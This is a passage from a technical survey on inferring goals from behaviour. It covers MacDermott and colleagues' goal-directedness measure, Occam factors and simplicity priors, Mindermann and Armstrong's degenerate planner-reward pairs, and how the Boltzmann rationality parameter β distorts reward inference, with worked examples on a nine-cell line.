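Both scores fall towards zero as the policy becomes more random, as they should. The gap between the columns is more surprising. At ε = 0.1, only one step in ten is random, yet the agent scores just 2.4 for the reward it is pursuing, while an optimal policy for that reward scores 37.8. This is probably because an ε-greedy agent, unlike a soft-optimal one, steps off the cliff as readily as it wastes a move in the open. The fitted model must match the agent's average reward, which the falls pull down, so β drops and the model predicts the ordinary steps badly too. A free utility function can avoid this by giving the cliff a smaller penalty.

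In the second experiment, MacDermott and colleagues used optimal policies and made the task easier by enlarging the goal from one square to as many as four along the top row and the back column.

| Goal squares | Known goal | Unknown goal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 ± 2.6 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 ± 0.5 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 ± 0.5 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 ± 0.6 |

With a larger goal, more policies do well, so doing well is weaker evidence of deliberate pursuit. The model predicts that a competent agent will spread its visits over all the goal squares, but the real policy always heads for the nearest ones. The known-goal score therefore halves as the goal grows from one square to three. MacDermott and colleagues do not explain why it rises slightly at four squares.

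The unknown-goal score stays high because the search can choose a narrower goal. A utility function that rewards only the nearest squares predicts the policy much better than the environment's reward does. Maps of where the agent spends its time support this explanation, since it heads for the same small area whether the goal has one square or four. For the single square, the unknown-goal score is lower than the known-goal score because the program gives only a lower bound. This would be impossible if the search had found the best utility function.

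### Maximising or averaging

For a known policy and a fixed class of utility functions, MEG needs no prior, so its score doesn't depend on how probability is distributed among the goals. It also avoids the integral over rewards that makes the evidence hard to compute. Gleave and Toyer noted in 2022 that researchers had demonstrated Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning only in fairly simple environments, while maximum-entropy methods had learned rewards for simulated robots. QVIRL has since narrowed this gap.

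The price is that maximising never charges for the size of the class. *Marginal likelihood computation for model selection and hypothesis testing* (2020) writes the evidence as

evidence = (highest likelihood) × (Occam factor),

where the Occam factor lies between 0 and 1 and measures how much of the prior fits the data. For the walker that always heads for cell 5, this factor is 27.5/110, or one quarter. MEG keeps the first term and drops the second.

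The missing factor can make a very large difference for rewards with more adjustable numbers. For a model with one adjustable number, *Bayesian Evidence and Model Selection* (2014) gives the Occam factor as the width of the range that fits the data divided by the width of the prior. With several numbers, these ratios multiply. If a long record of behaviour narrowed the reward in each of nine cells to a tenth of its prior range, the evidence would be a billionth of the highest likelihood.

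Without a prior over rewards, the two walkers on the line get the same score. Suppose the utility function can assign any number to each cell, and the observer again sees one step from every cell except cell 5. The walker that heads for cell 5 gets the highest possible score, 8 ln 2, or about 5.55. The erratic walker also gets this score, because its eight steps are the only optimal ones for the reward spread over cells 1, 5, 7 and 8.

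MacDermott and colleagues are aware of the danger and limit which variables the utility may depend on. In particular, they leave out the agent's own actions, since every deterministic policy is perfectly directed towards performing the actions it performs. They mention penalising complex utility functions as the other remedy, but do not develop it. Leaving out actions does not help on the line, where the erratic walker's reward depends only on cells. The CliffWorld experiments could not have exposed this weakness, because every policy in them was either optimal for a simple reward or a noisy version of such a policy. No utility function predicts random moves, so the low scores at high ε do not show that the class of utility functions is small enough. A better test would be a policy that assigns an arbitrary but fixed action to each square.

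Maximising also inflates scores when the observer has only a few recorded episodes instead of the full policy. MacDermott and colleagues propose averaging over the episodes and describe the result as an unbiased and consistent estimate. The estimate is consistent, since it approaches the true score as episodes accumulate, but it is biased upward because the observer chooses β after seeing the same episodes. For example, a mouse that chooses its direction by tossing a coin has a true score of zero. After one episode, the best β is infinite if the mouse went towards the cheese and minus infinity if it went away, so the estimate is 0.69 either way. After ten episodes, the estimate averages about 0.05.

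*A tutorial introduction to the minimum description length principle* describes normalised maximum likelihood, which penalises a class for its size without putting a prior on its members. It divides the best-fit probability of the observed data by the sum of the best-fit probabilities of every dataset that could have occurred. A class that can fit almost anything has a large sum and therefore a large penalty. On the line, with β fixed at ln 9, this sum is about 4.1, which equals a coin-tosser's average best likelihood ratio over the 256 patterns. Dividing 110 by 4.1 gives the walker that heads for cell 5 a ratio of about 27, almost the same as the 27.5 from averaging over a uniform prior.

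The penalty for fitting can matter a lot in small samples. For ten trials with an unknown probability of success, *Introduction to minimum message length inference* (2022) gives it as 2.22 bits, a factor of about 4.7. A mouse that heads for the cheese eight times out of ten has a best-fit likelihood ratio of 6.9 against random choice, which the penalty reduces to 1.5. At seven out of ten, the ratio falls from 2.3 to 0.5, so random choice becomes the better explanation. If a class of rewards can fit all 256 patterns on the line perfectly, the penalty is a factor of 256, which cancels the best-fit ratio of 256 and leaves every walker with a ratio of exactly 1.

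According to *Introduction to minimum message length inference*, the sum is infinite for many classes of models. It is finite when the number of possible action sequences is finite, but to compute it the program would have to find the best reward for each sequence. On the line, the number of sequences doubles with each step.

Averaging also has weaknesses. The Occam factor depends on the prior, so two observers with different priors assign different penalties to the same behaviour. Using the data to choose the prior is risky. *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization* (2022) gives an example in which the prior width with the highest evidence excludes the best solution, so the model predicts new data worse.

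The choice also affects which reward the observer infers. Choi and Kim proved that several earlier methods, including maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning, are equivalent to finding the most probable reward under a particular prior. The prior for maximum entropy is flat. They then used a flat prior to compare the most probable reward with the posterior mean on gridworlds. In all four settings where both methods produced a result, the mean was closer to the true reward. But in three of the four, a policy optimal for the most probable reward lost less value than one optimal for the mean.

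### Other environments and other agents

MEG measures how well a goal predicts behaviour only in the situations that the policy reaches. For example, two mice might both head straight for the cheese after going through a left door, and both wander at random after going through a right door. If one always goes left and the other always goes right, they differ in a single decision but get very different scores. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that changing the environment and scoring the system again might distinguish true goals from ones that match them only in familiar conditions, but they leave this to future work.

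Rajcic and Søgaard raise a question about how finely to specify a goal, which stems from the same limitation. A mouse in a maze may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry. If the same moves are best for all three goals, the goals get the same score. Moving the cheese or replacing it with other food could distinguish them, but there would always be finer distinctions left to test.

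Rajcic and Søgaard also point out that the measure models a single agent, whereas real agents respond to one another. When two mice compete for the cheese, each one's best move depends on the other's, and the computation needed to find the equilibrium grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. But an observer can score one mouse without computing the equilibrium by treating the other mouse's actual policy as part of the environment, though the score then applies only against that opponent. Even a bluff counts as goal-directed under this approach if the other mouse reliably falls for it.

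All of this requires access to an environment where the program can run different policies and record what happens. The program does not need a full causal model of the environment, but a log of past behaviour is not enough. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* notes that even with such access, experiments on behaviour can identify an agent's goal only under strong assumptions. The observer must see everything relevant and be free to design new environments, and the agent must pursue its goal optimally and carry it over perfectly to each new environment.

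## The argument that simplicity cannot reveal goals

To infer a goal from behaviour, an observer has to assume something about how the agent pursues it. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong (2018) argue that an observer who assumes as little as possible and relies on Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits, cannot find the right goal. They write about human preferences and do not ask whether a system has goals at all, but their argument also implies limits on what a simplicity prior can reveal about that question.

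Mindermann and Armstrong split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which maps reward functions to policies and so contains all of the agent's skill, errors and biases. The Bayesian model of 2007 fixes the planner in advance as the Boltzmann rule, and Orseau and colleagues fix it as near-optimal choice with an unknown error rate. Mindermann and Armstrong allow any planner, so every reward function fits every policy. This is because one possible planner returns the observed policy whatever reward function it receives.

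Observing an agent in new environments can resolve this ambiguity if the agent is known to be optimal, but not if its rationality is unknown, because its planner may have arbitrary quirks in each environment. Whatever a machine does to serve a person by inferring their reward, some reward that fits the person's behaviour gives the machine at least half the largest possible regret. Regret is the shortfall from the best achievable total reward.

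### Three pairs that fit any policy

For any deterministic policy, Mindermann and Armstrong build three planner-reward pairs that fit it, which they call degenerate. The table shows these pairs for the erratic walker on the line of nine cells. The observer saw the walker step right in cells 4 and 7 and left in the other observed cells. Suppose it also steps left in cell 5, which completes its policy.

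| Pair | Planner | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | Follows the walker's list of moves, whatever the reward | 0 for everything |
| Greedy | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for each move on the list, 0 for any other |
| Reversed | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for each move on the list, 0 for any other |

All three pairs predict every step, but they differ on how well the walker is doing. Under the greedy pair, it collects the largest possible reward. Under the reversed pair, it does as badly as it can at every step, and under the indifferent pair, its steps don't affect its reward. The walker's behaviour therefore leaves its rationality as uncertain as its goal.

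### Why a simplicity prior does not exclude them

Results of this kind usually disappear once the observer gives simpler hypotheses more weight. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length of the shortest program that outputs a description of an object. Anyone who has a planner and a reward that fit can produce the policy by running one on the other, so the policy is at most slightly more complex than the simplest pair that fits. A short piece of code also turns a program for the policy into any of the degenerate pairs. The greedy planner is a loop that tries each action and keeps the best, its reward is a check of whether an action matches the policy's, and the reversed pair only adds minus signs. If these conversions add at most c bits, then

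K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(any pair that fits) + c.

The size of c depends on the programming language. Someone could rig a language so that the symbol 0 stands for a person's true planner and reward, while every other pair takes an enormous number of symbols. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore call a language reasonable if c is small, and rely on intuition to judge what counts as small. This is slightly circular, because a language counts as reasonable only if it makes the degenerate pairs simple. However, the conversions are so elementary that a language would be strange if it took many symbols to express them.

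They also argue that the pair most people would accept as a description of a human being is much more complex than the degenerate pairs. It would have to specify, for example, how much irrelevant numbers affect the prices people will pay, and why this bias seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Judgements of what is rational also vary between cultures, and even within one person. This part of the argument is weaker, and they call it a conjecture. A complex pair could still be the shortest way to generate a complex policy. A physicist could likewise move all the initial conditions of the universe into its laws without making the whole description much longer, but few people would conclude from this that simplicity is useless in physics.

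This dispute hardly matters for measuring goal-directedness. Even if the true pair is the simplest, the degenerate pairs are only a few bits more complex, so a simplicity prior barely distinguishes a system with a goal from one without.

### Limits on the odds

The reversed pair causes the least trouble for measuring goal-directedness. Mistaking a goal for its opposite would be disastrous for a machine meant to help people, but it need not change the measured degree of goal-directedness, because both descriptions predict the same actions. A score based on predictive success can therefore be the same for both, as it is in MacDermott and colleagues' measure.

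The indifferent and greedy pairs matter more. An indifferent planner is a device, since it specifies what the system does directly, without using a goal. The greedy pair turns any device into an agent whose goal is to do what the device does. Orseau and colleagues' general theory gives a device or goal of ℓ bits a weight of 2⁻ˡ, so the number of bits needed to translate between the two descriptions limits the odds between them.

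The first translation is from agent to device. Suppose that, in a known environment, a program of *a* bits takes any goal and works out how an agent would pursue it, errors included. Adding this program to a goal gives a device that makes the same predictions as the agent and is *a* bits longer than the goal. Every goal in the agent mixture therefore has a matching device with 2^(−a) times its weight, so the odds in favour of an agent can never exceed 2^a. Orseau and colleagues concede this limit, noting that describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of such an interpreter.

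They do not work out the limit in the other direction. Suppose the system follows a deterministic rule of ℓ bits for T steps, and it takes *b* extra bits to turn a rule into a reward for following it. Every observed action is then the only best one for that reward. Averaging over the unknown error rate gives the T actions a probability of 1/(T + 1), as it did for the walker that always headed for cell 5. The agent mixture therefore gives them a probability of at least 2^(−ℓ−b)/(T + 1), and the device mixture cannot give them more than 1. Together,

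2^(−ℓ−b) / (T + 1) ≤ M_agent / M_device ≤ 2^a.

The ℓ appears in the lower limit only because the calculation allows the devices a total probability of 1. If every device is deterministic, each one that fits has an agent twin, and the lower limit rises to 2^(−b)/(T + 1). The factor of T + 1 arises because the observer doesn't know the error rate. Measured in bits, it grows slowly, reaching 20 bits after a million faultless steps. An observer who reserves half of the prior for agents that never err can replace it with a factor of two.

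These limits are wide enough that, with a 200-bit interpreter, the odds in favour of an agent could reach about 10⁶⁰ to 1, far higher than any in the gridworld experiments. When the only alternative hypothesis is a coin, each further step of the walker that heads for cell 5 raises the odds by the same factor on average. Under a universal prior, however, the odds eventually stop rising, at a level that depends on *a* and *b*, which depend on the programming language. Two observers with different languages could therefore watch the same system indefinitely and still disagree about whether it is an agent.

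Describing a go-playing network as an agent that wants to win is much shorter than listing its weights, but this advantage disappears because the device mixture also contains a short program that searches the game for winning moves. That program is longer than the goal only by the length of an interpreter. It would take an impractically long time to choose a move, but the universal prior does not depend on running time.

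### Replies and their price

One reply is to assume that the planner is Boltzmann-rational. This excludes the indifferent pair and, if β cannot be negative, the reversed one, but it keeps the greedy pair's reward. If the erratic walker gets 1 for each move on its list, then in every cell following the list is worth exactly one unit more than deviating, even after discounting. With β at ln 9, its eight observed steps have a probability of 0.9⁸, or about 0.43. The steps of the walker that heads for cell 5 have the same probability when cell 5 is its goal. The Boltzmann assumption may also be wrong, because people make systematic mistakes. Mindermann and Armstrong point out that repeated mistakes mislead an observer who expects random ones.

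An observer could also allow rewards only for states, not actions. On the line, this excludes almost nothing, because 510 of the 512 policies are the only optimal policy for some reward on the nine cells. To construct such a reward, the observer gives each cell a value so that the policy always moves to the more valuable of the two cells it can reach. Each cell's reward is its value minus 0.9 times the value of the cell the policy moves to next. The method fails only for the two policies that alternate between left and right from one cell to the next, because the rankings they require are circular. A short fixed program can construct these rewards, so turning nearly any device on the line into an agent still takes only a constant number of bits.

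The restriction excludes more in a game such as go, if only the final result earns a reward. But the observer has to decide what counts as a state, and Mindermann and Armstrong note that a state can include the whole history. Once the state records the agent's last move, a reward function over states can again reward the agent for following a list.

Limiting the complexity of only the planner or only the reward does not help either, because the greedy pair has a very simple planner and the indifferent pair has the simplest possible reward. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would exclude both pairs, but it would not exclude a pair that puts half of the list of moves in the planner and the other half in the reward.

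A prior that penalizes computing time is more promising. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016) study such a prior in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*. It divides a program's usual weight by the number of steps the program takes to produce the data, so doubling the running time lowers its weight as much as adding one bit to its length. A device that chooses a move by trying every sequence of 20 steps in four directions has to examine about 10¹² sequences, which adds a penalty of 40 bits. If agents are not penalized for planning, as in Orseau and colleagues' proposal, the agent description avoids this penalty. Its advantage then grows with the difficulty of the planning problem, so the odds in its favour no longer have a fixed upper limit.

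Leaving planning time unpenalised also favours spurious agents. A slow device is penalised for its running time, but an agent whose goal is to do whatever the device does may not be. Orseau and colleagues' doubled penalty for each bit of a goal is meant to offset this. Filan and colleagues provide a possible justification for the factor of two by showing that the original speed prior, which Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2002, already doubles the penalty for each bit of a program, up to a constant factor. Doubling the penalty on goals would therefore penalise agents and devices at the same rate for length, though it would not correct the unequal penalties for time.

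The two sides are nearly tied again if running time counts towards the complexity of both. An appendix to the long version of *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017) considers two such measures, program length plus running time and program length plus the logarithm of running time. The indifferent pair runs about as fast as the policy. The greedy pair can run the policy just once if its planner can read the reward's source code and recognise what the reward does. Otherwise, it is slower because it runs the policy once for every action it compares.

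A compromise would be to count the computation an agent uses to evaluate its reward but not the computation it uses to plan. Describing a slow device as an agent that imitates it would then score about as well as describing the device directly, and the agent description would win only where naming a goal saves a lot of search. This matches the intuition about go. However, whether to ignore planning depends on the observer's own resources, which cannot be inferred from the agent's moves. The choice of language also matters more under a speed prior. Translating a program into another language can turn t steps into t², which divides its weight by a further factor of t, so the penalty for translation is no longer fixed.

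Mindermann and Armstrong describe the extra assumptions an observer needs as normative, because they concern which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They infer that people must share some of these assumptions, since people often agree about what others want and when others are being irrational. An observer who measures goal-directedness needs such assumptions too, and must also decide which goal-free explanations to allow and how much to penalize them.

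### Measurement relative to a frame

Rajcic and Søgaard conclude more broadly that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively from a system's behaviour or its internal states. They compare a goal-directedness score to a reading that depends on the instrument used, and warn that researchers who look for intentional behaviour will always find some. They also question whether goals cause goal-directed behaviour. In one experiment they cite, mice learned a task by tracking their progress through its steps, without needing an explicit representation of the goal.

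Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) reach a similar conclusion in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*. They say that an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal and adapt its behaviour to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition depends on a choice by the observer, and they call the four choices together a reference frame. For example, an observer can count a stick in someone's hand as part of the person or part of the surroundings. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees can count as having that temperature as its goal. A policy that always responds to the same situation in the same way can count as adaptive, because its response depends on the situation, or as fixed, because the policy itself never changes.

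The argument about goals starts from the fact that a reward of zero fits any behaviour. An observer therefore needs another principle, such as Occam's razor or maximum entropy, to decide which goals are meaningful, and Abel and colleagues count that principle as part of the frame. Their whole case is philosophical, and they give no formal proof. The limits on the agent-device odds support their case in one setting, because under a universal prior the final verdict can depend on the observer's language however long the record is.

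But they also call the observer's choice arbitrary, which does not follow from the need to choose. They themselves suggest, following Dennett, that observers could choose frames by how well the frames predict or explain. By this standard, their example of a rock that wants to convince everyone it is a rock is a poor description, because the supposed wish does not improve our predictions. Speed is also relative to a reference frame, but we can still measure it. This comparison somewhat favors measures of agency, though, because physicists can convert a speed exactly from one frame to another, whereas the length of a program that translates between two languages only limits how far two observers' odds can differ.

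A measure can be useful even when it is relative to stated assumptions. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026), a paper about human control of AI systems, argues that formal measures answer the worry about subjectivity by making the interpretation explicit and relative to candidate goals. On this view, a high score shows that maximising some candidate goal approximates the behaviour well, but not that the agent has that goal. Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this use if researchers state the assumptions prominently and apply the measures only in suitable settings. They would rather study how goal-directed behaviour emerges in simulations, but acknowledge that a simulation may become outdated as the population it represents changes.

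Evidence from inside a system can settle some questions that behaviour leaves open. Another appendix to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* describes Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds a hand that only one unlikely pair of cards could beat, and she calls. She may want money and believe, from the cards, that she will probably win, or she may want to flatter Bob by losing and believe, from his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites in this hand, but her decision procedure would distinguish them. If she wants money, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half, whereas if she wants to flatter Bob, she estimates it from his behaviour and calls if it is below half.

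This works only if the observer knows what the parts of the procedure represent. A variable labelled "chance of winning" might track something else, and a brain has no labels. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* responds to Rajcic and Søgaard's criticisms by training separate models to decode an agent's internal map and plans, so that its actions can be compared with what it appears to represent. But Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that a goal is always fully inside the agent. A mouse may find cheese by looking for something yellow, and an observer who read only its internal states would conclude that its goal was to find yellow things rather than cheese.

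## How the rationality parameter changes the score

Assuming that an agent follows the Boltzmann rule reduces the choice of planner to a single number, β. The observer cannot determine β from the agent's actions alone.

### β and the scale of rewards

Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every action value by c, so

β × Q(s, a; cR) = cβ × Q(s, a; R).

The choice probabilities depend only on the product of β and the reward. On the line of nine cells, the agent steps right from cell 5 with probability 0.78 when the reward in cell 9 is 1 and β is 1. The probability is the same when the reward is 10 and β is 0.1. An observer therefore can't tell from the agent's choices whether it is choosing carefully with small rewards or carelessly with large ones.

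The width of the reward prior trades off against β in the same way. Ramachandran and Amir suggest Gaussian and Laplace priors, whose width σ sets how large rewards usually are. Drawing a reward from such a prior is equivalent to drawing one from the same prior with width 1 and multiplying it by σ. The evidence therefore depends on β and σ only through their product, so doubling σ has the same effect as doubling β.

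PolicyWalk's speed guarantee covers only some agents, because it requires rewards of order 1/N in an environment with N states. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* says that this is not really a restriction, since multiplying the rewards by a constant afterwards leaves the optimal policy unchanged. But at a fixed β, smaller rewards make the agent's choices more random. With 1,000 states, two actions, rewards between −0.001 and 0.001, a discount of 0.9 and β at 1, action values differ by at most 0.02, so the agent picks the better action at most 50.5 per cent of the time. Describing a competent agent with such small rewards requires a much larger β, and the bound on the number of steps grows exponentially with β.

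Virk, Amaglobeli and Syed (2025) measured the effect of assuming the wrong value of β in *Blind Inverse Game Theory*. They simulated two-player games with ten actions per player and inferred five reward weights from 10,000 samples of play. The weight vector had norm 1, and the true temperature, which is 1/β, was 2.

| Temperature used | Average error in the weights |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 2 (correct) | 0.14 |
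| 4 | 1.04 |
| Estimated from play | 0.12 |

The two large errors are almost entirely errors of scale. Halving the temperature halves the inferred weights, which puts them 0.5 away from a true vector of length 1. Doubling it doubles the weights, which puts them 1 away. The estimated temperature does as well as the correct one only because Virk and colleagues give their method the true length of the weight vector. When they supplied lengths between a tenth and ten times the true one, the relative sizes of the weights stayed accurate, but the estimated temperature was wrong by the same factor as the length.

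### Putting rewards on a common scale

A fitted β measures nothing about the agent until the observer fixes the scale of the rewards. Bobu and colleagues, who treat a low β as a sign that none of the robot's goals fits the behaviour, fix the scale by restricting every vector of reward weights to length 1. In *Feature Expansive Reward Learning* (2020), a robot whose estimate of β falls below a threshold stops adjusting its current reward and learns a new feature instead. Both methods use β as a rough score of how well the available goals explain the behaviour.

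Different definitions of the size of a reward give different values of β. Suppose an agent in cell 5 steps right 90 per cent of the time. An observer could say that it gets 1 in cell 9 and 0 elsewhere, or 0 in cell 9 and −1 elsewhere. These two reward functions differ by a constant, so they predict the same choices.

| What the observer sets to 1 | β with a reward in cell 9 | β with a penalty elsewhere |
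|---|---|---|
| Length of the reward vector | 1.76 | 4.99 |
| Highest reward minus lowest | 1.76 | 1.76 |
| Difference between the two action values in cell 5 | 2.20 | 2.20 |

For a 90 per cent chance of stepping right, β times the difference in action values must equal ln 9, or 2.20. With a reward of 1 in cell 9, this difference is 1.25, so β is 1.76. The penalty version has eight entries of −1, so its length is √8. Scaling it to length 1 divides the difference in action values by √8, so β must be √8 times as large to keep the 90 per cent chance.

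Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, use a normalisation that avoids this problem. From all the rewards that differ from the given one only in ways that cannot affect the ranking of policies, they choose the one with the smallest norm and divide it by that norm. Adding a constant is one such change on the line, so both descriptions of the agent would get the same β. This depends on the walk never ending. *Learning Sequential Mobility Choice* (2026), a review of methods for inferring travellers' preferences, warns that constant shifts are harmless only if episode length is fixed or controlled.

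Setting the range of rewards to 1 is simpler and relates naturally to β. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that the temperature determines how far apart the lowest and highest inferred rewards are. But with this choice, β depends on the discount. If each step of delay multiplied rewards by 0.99 instead of 0.9, the same behaviour in cell 5 would give a β of 1.15 instead of 1.76. Normalising the action values removes this dependence, but the difference between action values varies from cell to cell, so the observer has to choose a cell or use an average.

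None of these rules makes β comparable between environments. The chance of a correct step is easier to interpret because it doesn't change when the rewards are rescaled. The same is true of the gain in predictive accuracy that MacDermott and colleagues report after fitting β.

### One mistake on the line

The nine-goal example is already normalised, because a step towards the goal is always worth one unit more than a step away. If p is the assumed probability of a step towards the goal, then β = ln(p/(1 − p)). As before, the observer sees one step from every cell except cell 5, and a step from the goal cell has probability 1/2.

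For the walker that always heads for cell 5, the likelihood of cell 5 is p⁸. Cells 4 and 6 each have a likelihood of p⁷/2, cells 3 and 7 have p⁶(1 − p)/2, and so on outwards. Adding all nine, dividing by 9 and comparing with the coin's 1/256 gives

evidence ratio = (256/9) × [p⁸ + p⁷ + p⁶(1 − p) + p⁵(1 − p)² + p⁴(1 − p)³].

Now suppose that another walker behaves in the same way except that it steps left in cell 1, into the wall. Counting its steps towards and away from each goal gives

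evidence ratio = (256/9) × [p⁷q + p⁶q + p⁵q² + 1.5p⁴q³ + 0.5p³q⁴], where q = 1 − p.

| Assumed p | β | Always heads for cell 5 | Same, with one mistake | Erratic walker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.41 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 0.83 |
| 0.9 | 2.20 | 27.5 | 3.1 | 0.10 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 53 | 0.54 | 0.001 |
| 1 | infinite | 57 | 0 | 0 |

When β is zero, every goal predicts a coin toss, so no behaviour can count for or against a goal. As β grows, the flawless walker's score approaches 57, but a single wrong step eventually rules out every goal. The score of the walker with one mistake falls below 1 at a p of about 0.98. At 0.99, cell 5 alone still predicts the eight steps 2.4 times as well as the coin, but averaging over nine goals brings the ratio below 1.

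Raising β does not help separate goals from habits. The agent wired to step right everywhere makes no mistakes if its goal is cell 9, so its ratio against the coin rises from 7.7 at p = 0.9 to 13.4 at p = 0.99.

β also determines how much complexity an observer should accept in order to explain a mistake. Replacing a correct step with a wrong one divides a goal's likelihood by e^β, which is 9 when p is 0.9 and 99 when p is 0.99. These factors are worth 3.2 and 6.6 bits. Suppose a reward five bits more complex than "cell 5" turned the stray step into a correct one. The simpler goal would remain more probable at 0.9, and the more complex one would overtake it at 0.99.

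In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards* (2024), a large β makes the likelihood ratios so extreme that the reward prior hardly matters. The search procedure therefore softens the likelihood ratio by raising it to a power. This is reasonable when searching for a good reward, but softened likelihoods are no longer probabilities, so they cannot be used in an evidence ratio.

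β is negative when p is below one half. A walker that always moves away from cell 5 has a ratio of 0.002 at p = 0.9 but 27.5 at p = 0.1. An observer who allows negative values therefore counts reliable avoidance as pursuit, as MEG does. One could instead keep β positive and include a penalty in cell 5 among the candidate rewards. This is equivalent under the soft-optimal policies that MacDermott and colleagues use, but not under the 2007 model, which assumes perfect choices after the next step. There, an agent in cell 3 could still avoid cell 5 after stepping either way, so the model predicts that both directions are equally likely and cannot explain why the walker moves to the end of the line.

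### Why overestimating rationality is worse

A longer record does not correct a wrong β. Suppose that the goal is known to be cell 5, the agent steps towards it a fraction r of the time, and the observer assumes p. On average, each step outside cell 5 changes the log of the likelihood ratio against the coin by

r ln(2p) + (1 − r) ln(2(1 − p)).

For an agent that chooses the right action for its goal 80 per cent of the time, the average change per step in the log-odds for that goal is +0.10 if the observer assumes an accuracy of 0.6, +0.15 for 0.9, and −0.24 for 0.99. After 100 typical steps, the observer who assumes 0.99 would have odds of about 18 billion to 1 against the goal.

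Setting the expression to zero gives the success rate above which the evidence favours a goal in the long run. This threshold is 0.55 for an assumed p of 0.6, 0.73 for 0.9 and 0.85 for 0.99. The expression is positive whenever p lies between one half and the agent's true success rate. Underestimating rationality therefore only slows the accumulation of evidence for a real goal, whereas overestimating it can make the agent's behaviour count as evidence against that goal.

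Experiments on reward inference find a similar asymmetry, in which assuming too low a β does much less harm than assuming too high a one. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues, 2022) simulated people giving a robot five pieces of feedback in small gridworlds. The robot used the true β, a default of 1, or a value fitted to earlier feedback on known rewards. When the simulated people were very error-prone, the default made decisions clearly worse, while the fitted value did about as well as the true one.

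In their 2026 paper on QVIRL, Bajgar and colleagues tested every pairing of four true and four assumed values of β, covering behaviour from random to optimal, with 1, 7 or 15 demonstrations and 30 random seeds. They compared the probabilities that the learner and the demonstrator gave to the best action, and found that slightly underestimating β was better than overestimating it. With little data, the learner did best when it assumed a lower β than the demonstrator's. With more data, the best assumed value depended more on the demonstrator's true β.

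Ghosal and colleagues offer a theoretical explanation of the asymmetry, but only part of it is correct. They show correctly that after a mistake, the likelihood of the true reward is at most exp(−β × the value lost), which matches what happens on the line. They also claim that if a person is optimal, the true reward has the highest possible likelihood whatever β the robot assumes. This is false, and their proof leaves out the normaliser of the choice formula. For example, if the true reward is 1 in cell 9, a reward of 2 in cell 9 gives every step to the right a higher probability at any finite positive β. The long-run calculation above explains the asymmetry without this claim.

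### The goal survives a wrong β better than the score does

A wrong β distorts the inferred goal much less than it distorts the evidence that the agent has a goal. For the walker with one mistake, cell 5 is the most probable goal at every p between one half and 1. Its posterior probability is 0.19, 0.44 and 0.49 when p is assumed to be 0.6, 0.9 and 0.99, and the corresponding evidence ratios are 1.6, 3.1 and 0.54. The mistake lowers the likelihood of nearly every goal by the same factor, and this factor mostly cancels in the posterior.

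Skalse and Abate give a general version of this result. An observer who sees the agent's whole policy and assumes any positive β, however wrong, still infers a reward that ranks all policies correctly, because the error only scales the reward up or down. Inference is less robust to errors in other parameters. Even the slightest error in the discount can produce a reward at a distance of 0.5 from the true one, on a scale from 0 to 1, and at that distance the two rewards are almost unrelated. A wrong β can still distort the evidence ratio, because a prior that fixes the size of the rewards prevents them from scaling to compensate.

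Whether reward inference seems fragile also depends on how one measures error. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong and Bhatia, 2022) shows that small, carefully constructed errors in the model of behaviour can make the inferred reward arbitrarily wrong, but that under certain assumptions the error in the reward is at most proportional to the error in the model. Skalse and Abate object that Hong and Bhatia measure the plain distance between two rewards, which can be large even when the rewards rank every policy identically. Virk and colleagues' errors of 0.50 and 1.04 are also plain distances, and would be almost zero on Skalse and Abate's scale.

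Assuming the wrong kind of irrationality can distort the inferred reward more than choosing the wrong β. *Human irrationality* (2021) compares inference that uses the correct model of a person's bias with inference that treats everyone as Boltzmann-rational with β set to 10. The loss from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases. For example, a short-sighted person may head for a small reward nearby because a larger one lies beyond their planning horizon, and assuming Boltzmann rationality leads to the wrong inference that the larger one is worth little to them. Ghosal and colleagues found that fitting β recovered part of such losses for short-sighted people and for people who fixate on the most intense moments of an experience, but not for people who overestimate the chance of good outcomes.

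### Cheap and costly mistakes

If every wrong step lowers the return by one unit, the Boltzmann rule gives a constant error rate. With realistic action values, the error rate varies between cells. Suppose the agent gets 1 for every step it spends in cell 5, with a discount of 0.9. In cell 1, stepping left into the wall delays its arrival by one step and lowers the discounted return by 0.66. In cell 4, stepping left lowers it by 1.71, because the delay is two steps and the reward is closer.

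When β is 2, a Boltzmann-rational agent makes the mistake in cell 1 about 21 per cent of the time and the one in cell 4 about 3 per cent of the time. Its average chance of a correct step over the eight cells is 0.91. The table compares its likelihood ratios for cell 5, against the coin, with those for an agent that makes a mistake 10 per cent of the time in every cell.

| Record of eight steps | Boltzmann, β = 2 | Constant error rate of 0.1 |
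|---|---|---|
| No mistakes | 121 | 110 |
| One mistake, in cell 1 | 32 | 12 |
| One mistake, in cell 4 | 3.9 | 12 |

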